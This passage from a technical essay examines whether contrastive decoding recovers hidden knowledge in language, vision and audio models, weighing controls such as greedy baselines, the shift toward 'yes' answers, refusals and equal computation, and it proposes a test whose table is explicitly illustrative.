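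On four sets of competition mathematics problems, this improved the accuracy of post-trained Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters by about 3–5%. The results were similar to those of MTI, an earlier method that also acts only at uncertain positions. These gains are good evidence that contrast can still help after post-training. Some of the improvement may come from sharpening, though, because the baseline was sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and the contrast is designed to make the model more certain at difficult steps.

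*Lost in Contrast* (2026) found that in models that answer questions about images, contrasting two predictions can turn a correct "I don't know" into a wrong answer. Instructions that allow the model to abstain make abstaining more likely in both predictions, so subtracting the weaker one removes part of that effect.

### Borrowing the base model's uncertainty

A base model's better calibration can be used without changing what the tuned model writes. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the tuned model answer, then feed the answer to its base model and use the average probability the base model assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, this cut calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.173 to 0.031. On Natural Questions it fell from 0.453 to 0.246, which is still high. Across five datasets and three model families, the error was on average 42.9% lower than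 with the best alternative that needed no labelled answers.

Running the base model takes extra time, so Tan and colleagues also trained a small linear layer to estimate the base model's final state from the tuned model's. This kept most of the improvement. Either version can show a user that an answer is doubtful, but neither supplies a better answer.

The base model's confidence is less informative when the base and tuned models would give different answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* that it underestimates the tuned model's accuracy in these cases. They adjust the tuned model's temperature using only questions on which the two models agree.

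*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a less favourable result for five Qwen3 models, where confidence from the base model did poorly compared with agreement among repeated samples. Huang and colleagues found agreement barely better than chance at separating errors from correct answers, but they tested only answers the model was already confident of. In those cases, samples mostly agree whether or not the answer is right.

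One could instead decode from the base model, giving up some of the tuned version's ability to follow instructions, but the base model's uncertainty may not last. Yang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter base model write most of a response and let a small tuned model supply single words where the base model was unsure. A few such words, mostly near the beginning, were enough to lower the branching factor towards that of a tuned model.

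The usual contrast, with the tuned model as the expert and the base model as the amateur, makes overconfidence worse because it exaggerates whatever tuning added. Suppose a base model favours a wrong name over the right one by 2 to 1, and tuning raises this to 47.5 to 1. Contrast at β = 0.5 raises it further, to about 230 to 1. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) uses this exaggeration to recover text on which a developer has fine-tuned a model, and Ichinose and colleagues used it to generate training data.

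Restoring uncertainty requires averaging the two predictions instead of subtracting one:

score = (1 − w) × tuned logit + w × base logit

At w = 0.5, the odds in favour of the wrong name in the example fall to about 10 to 1. If post-training works as the theory behind emulated fine-tuning assumes, setting w to 0.5 is equivalent to doubling the penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. Sampling would produce the right name more often, but greedy decoding would still choose the wrong one, because both models rank it first. Greedy decoding would choose the right name only if the base model gave it odds of more than 47.5 to 1 over the wrong one.

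## Are the gains recovered knowledge or something else?

A decoding method recovers knowledge when it makes a model give correct answers that the model encodes but seldom outputs. Several other changes also raise scores, so a higher score doesn't prove that a method recovered knowledge. In DoLa's results on TruthfulQA, for example, much of the improvement in written answers came from fewer refusals.

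### Six rival explanations

| Explanation | Sign in the results | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Less randomness | The gain appears against sampling but not against greedy decoding | Compare with greedy decoding, and with the plausibility mask alone |
| A shift toward one answer option | Accuracy rises where that option is right and falls where it is wrong | Report the two accuracies separately, and try adding a constant to that option's score |
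| Length or format | More answers are readable, or longer answers score higher | Compare answers of equal length, and mark them by hand |
| Fewer refusals | The model attempts more questions but is no more accurate on those it attempts | Tell the baseline model to answer every question |
| Tuned settings | The gain shrinks on a test that played no part in choosing the settings | Choose settings on separate data, with as many trials for the baseline |
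| Extra computation | A majority vote or a larger model gains as much | Give every method the same computation |

Removing randomness can greatly increase accuracy. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 70% on every question, sampling scores 70% and greedy decoding scores 100%. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) found greedy decoding more accurate than nucleus sampling for all four image-reading models it tested on questions about objects in pictures. It also found greedy decoding better than sampling for a 3-billion-parameter model on MMLU's text questions.

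Tuning can produce an apparent gain even when no setting improves the model. Suppose that ten useless settings each change 20 answers on a 200-question test, and that each change is equally likely to correct an error or introduce one. The typical net change is about 4.5 answers in either direction. If the settings behave independently, the best of the ten will gain about seven answers on average, or 3.4 percentage points.

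If the gains are recovered knowledge, they should persist under all six controls. They should also include answers that the model seldom gives when sampled, because a method that only reorders common answers finds little that sampling would miss.

### Saying yes more often

The clearest tests use models that take images or sound as well as text. Researchers can remove or distort the image, so they know what information the amateur lacks, and they can check whether an object is in the picture. POPE, a widely used test, consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the correct answer to half of them is yes.

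Visual contrastive decoding uses one model as both expert and amateur, but gives the amateur a copy of the image with random noise added. Without a clear picture, the amateur should rely on learned associations and name objects that usually appear in such scenes. Subtracting its prediction from the expert's should then suppress mentions of objects that aren't in the image.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that this is not why scores rise. They tested LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open image-reading model, under greedy decoding. Because half the correct answers are yes, its accuracy and its share of yes answers determine the last two columns here:

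| Images and method | Accuracy | Yes answers | Present objects found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs, greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| COCO photographs, contrast | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA photographs, greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA photographs, contrast | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

Contrast makes the model answer yes more often on both the COCO and the GQA questions. This raises accuracy on COCO, where the model answers yes too rarely, and lowers it on GQA, where it already answers yes too often. The amateur, which is the same model given a noisy image, tends to answer no, so subtracting its prediction makes yes more likely.

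Two deliberately crude controls did about as well as visual contrastive decoding. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no were close. On COCO, the second control beat visual contrastive decoding in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, although it adds no information about the image.

Many of the original gains also came from experiments with sampling, where the plausibility mask can improve accuracy by itself. In one example, LLaVA gave "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no", the correct answer, 91.2%, so sampling would be wrong 8.8% of the time. With α at 0.1, the mask removes any answer less than a tenth as likely as the top one. The cut-off here is 9.12%, so the mask removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly.

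On GQA, the mask alone raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points over plain sampling, compared with 2.0 for visual contrastive decoding, 1.2 for self-introspective decoding and 0.9 for instruction contrastive decoding. In self-introspective decoding, the amateur is given only the least relevant parts of the image, and in instruction contrastive decoding it is given a misleading instruction. Yin and colleagues conclude that the gains have nothing to do with reducing invented objects. That goes slightly too far, since the mask accounts for only about 70% of the largest average gain, but the remaining 0.6 points came with a higher share of yes answers.

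Even the scoring program can create a shift toward yes. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) compared two ways of reading a model's answer from its logits. The model wrote "Yes" on 43% of 9,000 questions. When the program compared two other tokens for yes and no, which the model never generated, it recorded a yes on 76% of the hardest questions. Evaluators should therefore check that their scoring rule agrees with the text the model writes.

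### Does the correction depend on the error?

A method that corrects mistakes should lower the score for "yes" more when the object is absent from the image than when it is present. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-v1.5-7B in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026). They applied early exit to every layer and compared the logits of "yes" and "no" under the normal input and the amateur's input.

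The model had the information needed for a selective correction. From layer 8 of 32, a linear probe could predict quite accurately whether the object was present. But contrast with a noisy image pushed 96.5% of the false yes answers further toward yes. The average push was 3.3 logits when the object was absent and 3.6 when it was present.

Bendre and colleagues then measured how often the size of the push would correctly separate a false yes from a true one. Chance is 50%. The noisy-image method scored 52%, the misleading instruction 64%, and the method based on irrelevant image parts 69%. The two higher scores were still not useful in practice, because the misleading instruction's average shifts for false and true yeses differed by only 0.11 logits, and the method based on irrelevant image parts pushed both toward yes. A correction built to be selective scored 88% or more, so the measure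 can detect selectivity.

One weakness of this part of the analysis is that it includes only questions to which the model had already said yes. Many of the gains on POPE come from turning a wrong no into a correct yes. A further experiment covers this gap by using all 9,000 questions. It replaces each method's varying correction with its own average, so that every question gets the same push:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with a constant push |
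|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| Misleading instruction | 85.04% | 84.93% |
| Irrelevant image parts | 85.89% | 86.43% |

Greedy decoding scored about 85.5%. The best constant, chosen on the same questions, reached 86.86%. If contrast were retrieving information about individual images, removing the variation between images should have lowered accuracy noticeably. Accuracy fell only for the misleading instruction, by just 0.11 points.

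Bendre and colleagues also had three models describe 500 photographs. The table shows the share of descriptions that mention at least one object missing from the picture:

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with noisy-image contrast | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the mask alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
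| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

This comparison puts contrast at some disadvantage, because the descriptions produced with contrast were sampled, while the others were decoded greedily. But when Yin and colleagues added contrast to greedy decoding, the share of faulty descriptions still rose, from 21.6% to 25.4% in their set-up.

LLaVA scored 51.4% when random noise of the same average size replaced the contrast, better than the 57.2% it scored with the contrast. I find this result less striking than it sounds, because the experiment is close to a second test of the mask alone. The mask was still in place, and the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.38 logits, so it would seldom reorder the leading tokens.

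### Which methods survive the criticism?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *CONCOR* that existing tests mix several effects, but they found one contrast method that improves answers about both present and absent objects. AvisC, which builds its amateur by altering the visual input according to the model's attention, raised the share of present objects found from 74.4% to 76.0% and cut false alarms from 8.1% to 7.0%. A shift toward answering yes can't produce both improvements, but a reduction in randomness can, and ruling that out would require a greedy baseline.

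The method based on irrelevant image parts had slightly higher overall accuracy than AvisC (84.7% vs. 84.5%), but it produced more false alarms than the baseline. Ranking the two by accuracy alone would therefore favour it, even though its correction is less convincing.

To measure the correction directly, Chen and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about 2,000 images. For each option, they subtracted the amateur's logit from the expert's, before any masking. They compared the average difference for objects in the picture with the average for absent objects. A higher average for the objects in the picture means that contrast favours the right objects. Some methods favoured them consistently, while others made larger corrections with more errors. This helps explain why a stronger contrast improves some methods and harms others.

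They also found that contrast makes descriptions wordier by adding adjectives and numbers, which can cause new mistakes later. A model invented an object in 31.7% of its continuations when the opening had extra descriptive words but no extra objects, compared with 20.0% after a neutral opening. The continuations were equally long. Some of a method's effect in free text therefore comes from changes to the surrounding words.

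Other developers have adopted some of the controls. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) reports that the gains from its decoding method persist when every method uses greedy decoding. This answers the objection about randomness, but the paper reports only accuracy and F1 for POPE, which don't distinguish better recognition from a shift toward answering yes. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) tracks the share of yes answers and reports that its method, which doesn't use contrast, makes that share less biased.

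### A model that claims it cannot hear

The most encouraging results come from audio models. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares four contrast methods with greedy decoding on three models, keeping each method's settings the same across all models and tests. This table shows three of the methods. The amateur receives no audio in the first and a noisy recording in the second.

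| Model and test | Greedy | No sound | Noisy sound | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, SAKURA | 69.6% | 82.7% | 77.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAU | 67.8% | 71.6% | 70.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAR | 45.1% | 54.3% | 53.1% | 51.6% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio, SAKURA | 75.0% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 70.9% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio, MMAU | 62.1% | 59.2% | 64.1% | 59.7% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio, MMAR | 48.1% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 47.2% |
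| Audio Flamingo 3, SAKURA | 74.2% | 76.8% | 76.3% | 67.4% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | 75.0% | 73.9% | 72.8% | 70.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAR | 60.8% | 61.0% | 60.0% | 54.9% |

SAKURA tests whether a model can identify, for example, the animal making a sound or the emotion a speaker expresses. MMAU and MMAR require more reasoning. The 13-point gain for Qwen2.5-Omni can't come from reduced randomness, since the baseline has none, or from tuning settings separately for each test. But the other two models gained little or lost accuracy.

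Lin and colleagues explain the difference by sorting the models' mistakes. About two-thirds of Qwen2.5-Omni's errors were either claims that it had received no audio or guesses and refusals. The two input-based methods corrected 41% and 34% of these, but only 23% of its errors with a stated reason and 19% of its bare wrong assertions. DeSTA2.5-Audio mostly gave reasons for its wrong answers, and Audio Flamingo 3 almost always just asserted them, so both models made few of the errors that contrast corrects most often.

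Contrast seems to work here by changing how the answer begins. Without sound, the amateur tends to begin with words such as "Hmm" or "Sorry", and subtracting its prediction makes those openings less likely. When contrast changed the first token of a response that claimed there was no audio, the final answer became correct 56% of the time, compared with 10.5% when the token stayed the same. For errors with a stated reason, the rates were nearly equal, at 23.6% and 22.6%.

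Much of this improvement looks like a reduction in refusals. The model evidently could use the sound, and contrast stopped it from claiming the recording was silent, so in a sense the method did bring out a hidden ability. But a model pushed to choose an option will sometimes be right by luck. On SAKURA's emotion questions, contrast corrected 32.5% of the false claims of silence, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On gender questions it corrected 70.7%, compared with 50% for guessing between two. A simple control would be to instruct the model to use the recording and always choose an option.

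Correct answers were fairly safe. Qwen2.5-Omni kept 94.4% of them, Audio Flamingo 3 kept 93.8% and DeSTA2.5-Audio kept 91.1%. Even so, small losses matter when a model is already accurate. If a method corrects a share c of errors and spoils a share s of correct answers, it breaks even when the model's accuracy is:

c / (c + s)

For DeSTA2.5-Audio, contrast corrects about 18% of errors of the model's main type and spoils 8.9% of its correct answers. At these rates, contrast would break even at an accuracy of about 67%. Above that, it would spoil more answers than it corrected.

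### What carries over to text

The warnings about sampled baselines, refusals, tuned settings and yes-or-no questions apply equally to text. StrategyQA and BoolQ, which appeared in several earlier experiments, have only yes-or-no answers, so researchers should report accuracy separately for questions whose answer is yes and those whose answer is no.

The bias toward yes doesn't necessarily carry over to text models. It arose because models tend to answer no without the picture, and a smaller text model used as the amateur need not have a similar tendency. An image-based amateur also lacks part of the input, whereas a small text model gets the whole question but has less knowledge. Classifier-free guidance is the closest parallel in text, because its amateur usually lacks the prompt.

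The gains that O'Brien and Lewis found on school word problems hold up well against these objections, though they were gains in reasoning rather than factual recall. Both sides of their main comparison used greedy decoding, the answers were numbers rather than multiple-choice options, and moderate contrast helped models of every size tested, so a lucky setting is unlikely to explain the gains.

Contrast can bring out stored facts when the amateur lacks exactly those facts. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* uses a model from before fine-tuning as the amateur and can check the output against the facts that researchers implanted. This is a much easier case than recalling an obscure record label, because the two models differ by only one narrow round of training, while a large model and a small one differ in many ways.

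### Equal settings and equal computation

In the fairest text-only comparison here, the answers are in the prompt. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave six instruction-tuned models a passage and a question. Some passages were ordinary, while others contained an altered fact that contradicted what the models had learned. Each contrast method used one setting, chosen on development data, for every model and test. Context-aware decoding, the basic method, subtracts the model's prediction without the passage from its prediction with the passage.

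| Method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed, relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Prompt to use only the passage | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| Both together | 69.9 | 71.1 | 1.21 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

Contrast beats the better prompt on altered passages by more than five points, so prompting doesn't explain its effect. But on ordinary passages, it turns 12.2% of correct answers into wrong ones. Some of those changes are sampling variation, though Lee and colleagues report that drawing a second sample without contrast turns fewer correct answers wrong.

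Accept-or-Repair avoids most of this damage. It samples an answer without contrast and keeps it if the words occur in the passage. Otherwise it tries up to two more times with contrast, and it can reject an attempt that repeats the model's answer without the passage. Averaged over the two kinds of passage, it scores 7.4 points above sampling. When Lee and colleagues replaced the contrastive attempts with ordinary ones using either prompt, the score fell by 3.0 to 3.9 points, so roughly half of the gain comes from checking the answer and trying again, and the rest from contrast.

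The experiment measures whether a model follows a text, which is different from recalling a fact. When a passage has been altered, the "correct" answer is deliberately false, and the method works by suppressing what the model remembers. A method that does this well could easily make recall worse.

The best evidence that contrast helps at equal computation is O'Brien and Lewis's finding that it improves a majority vote. I would still like to see the vote without contrast repeated at several temperatures. A small amateur adds less computation than one extra sample would, so the natural comparison for a single contrastive answer is greedy decoding with a better prompt. Guidance takes nearly twice as much computation as ordinary decoding, so a fair test would compare a vote over eight ordinary samples with a vote over four guided ones.

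Long answers don't suit a simple vote. For these, *Integrative Decoding* (2024) describes a method in which the model picks the most consistent of its own answers. The paper's own method adds several sets of logits together, which it calls somewhat the opposite of contrastive decoding. *Monitoring Decoding* (2025) compares greedy decoding, DoLa and several consistency methods, and claims about factual accuracy need this kind of comparison.

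### A test for a current model

A test for recovered facts could use a current instruction-tuned model with open weights and 2,000 questions whose answers are names. Names leave little room for lucky guesses, and there is no yes or no to favour. The steps would be:

1. Draw 100 ordinary samples per question and sort the questions by how many are correct.
2. Choose settings for every method on separate questions, allowing each the same number of trials, and publish them before running the test.
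3. Run greedy decoding with the best prompt found, including an instruction to answer every question.
4. Run the contrast method with the same prompt and greedy choice of tokens.
5. Run it again with the amateur reading an unrelated question.
6. Count the answers corrected and spoiled in each group, along with refusals and answer lengths.

The fifth step corresponds to the constant push in the image experiments. An amateur given the wrong question still penalises common words but has no information about this particular answer. If it helps as much as an amateur given the right question, the method is probably not retrieving facts. The plausibility mask needs no separate run because it never removes the top token, which greedy decoding always picks.

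The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Correct samples out of 100 | Questions | Correct under greedy decoding | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain | Net gain, unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0 | 8 | 0 | +8 | +2 |
| 1–9 | 400 | 20 | 19 | 4 | +15 | +5 |
| 10–49 | 400 | 180 | 44 | 27 | +17 | +14 |
| 50–100 | 400 | 390 | 2 | 12 | −10 | −5 |
| Total | 2,000 | 590 | 73 | 43 | +30 | +16 |

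The number of correct answers rises from 590 to 620 out of 2,000, or from 29.5% to 31.0%. The margin of error is about twice the square root of the number of answers that changed (73 + 43), which is 21 or 22 answers, so the true gain is probably between 8 and 52 answers.

The first two rows matter most for hidden knowledge. A correct answer with a 3% probability has a 5% chance of never appearing in 100 samples, so most answers in the first row have a probability below 3%. In these two rows, the contrast method gains 23 answers and the control gains seven. The difference of 16 answers, 0.8% of all questions, is the best estimate of what the proper amateur recovered. In the third row, the control does almost as well as the real method, so most of that gain comes from a general preference for less common words.

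Whether a user would benefit depends on how their questions are distributed across the four rows. If a user had easier questions, with 20%, 10%, 10% and 60% in the respective rows, then at the same rates the method would gain about ten correct answers per 1,000 questions in the first three rows and lose 15 in the last. The user would get about five fewer correct answers than with greedy decoding.
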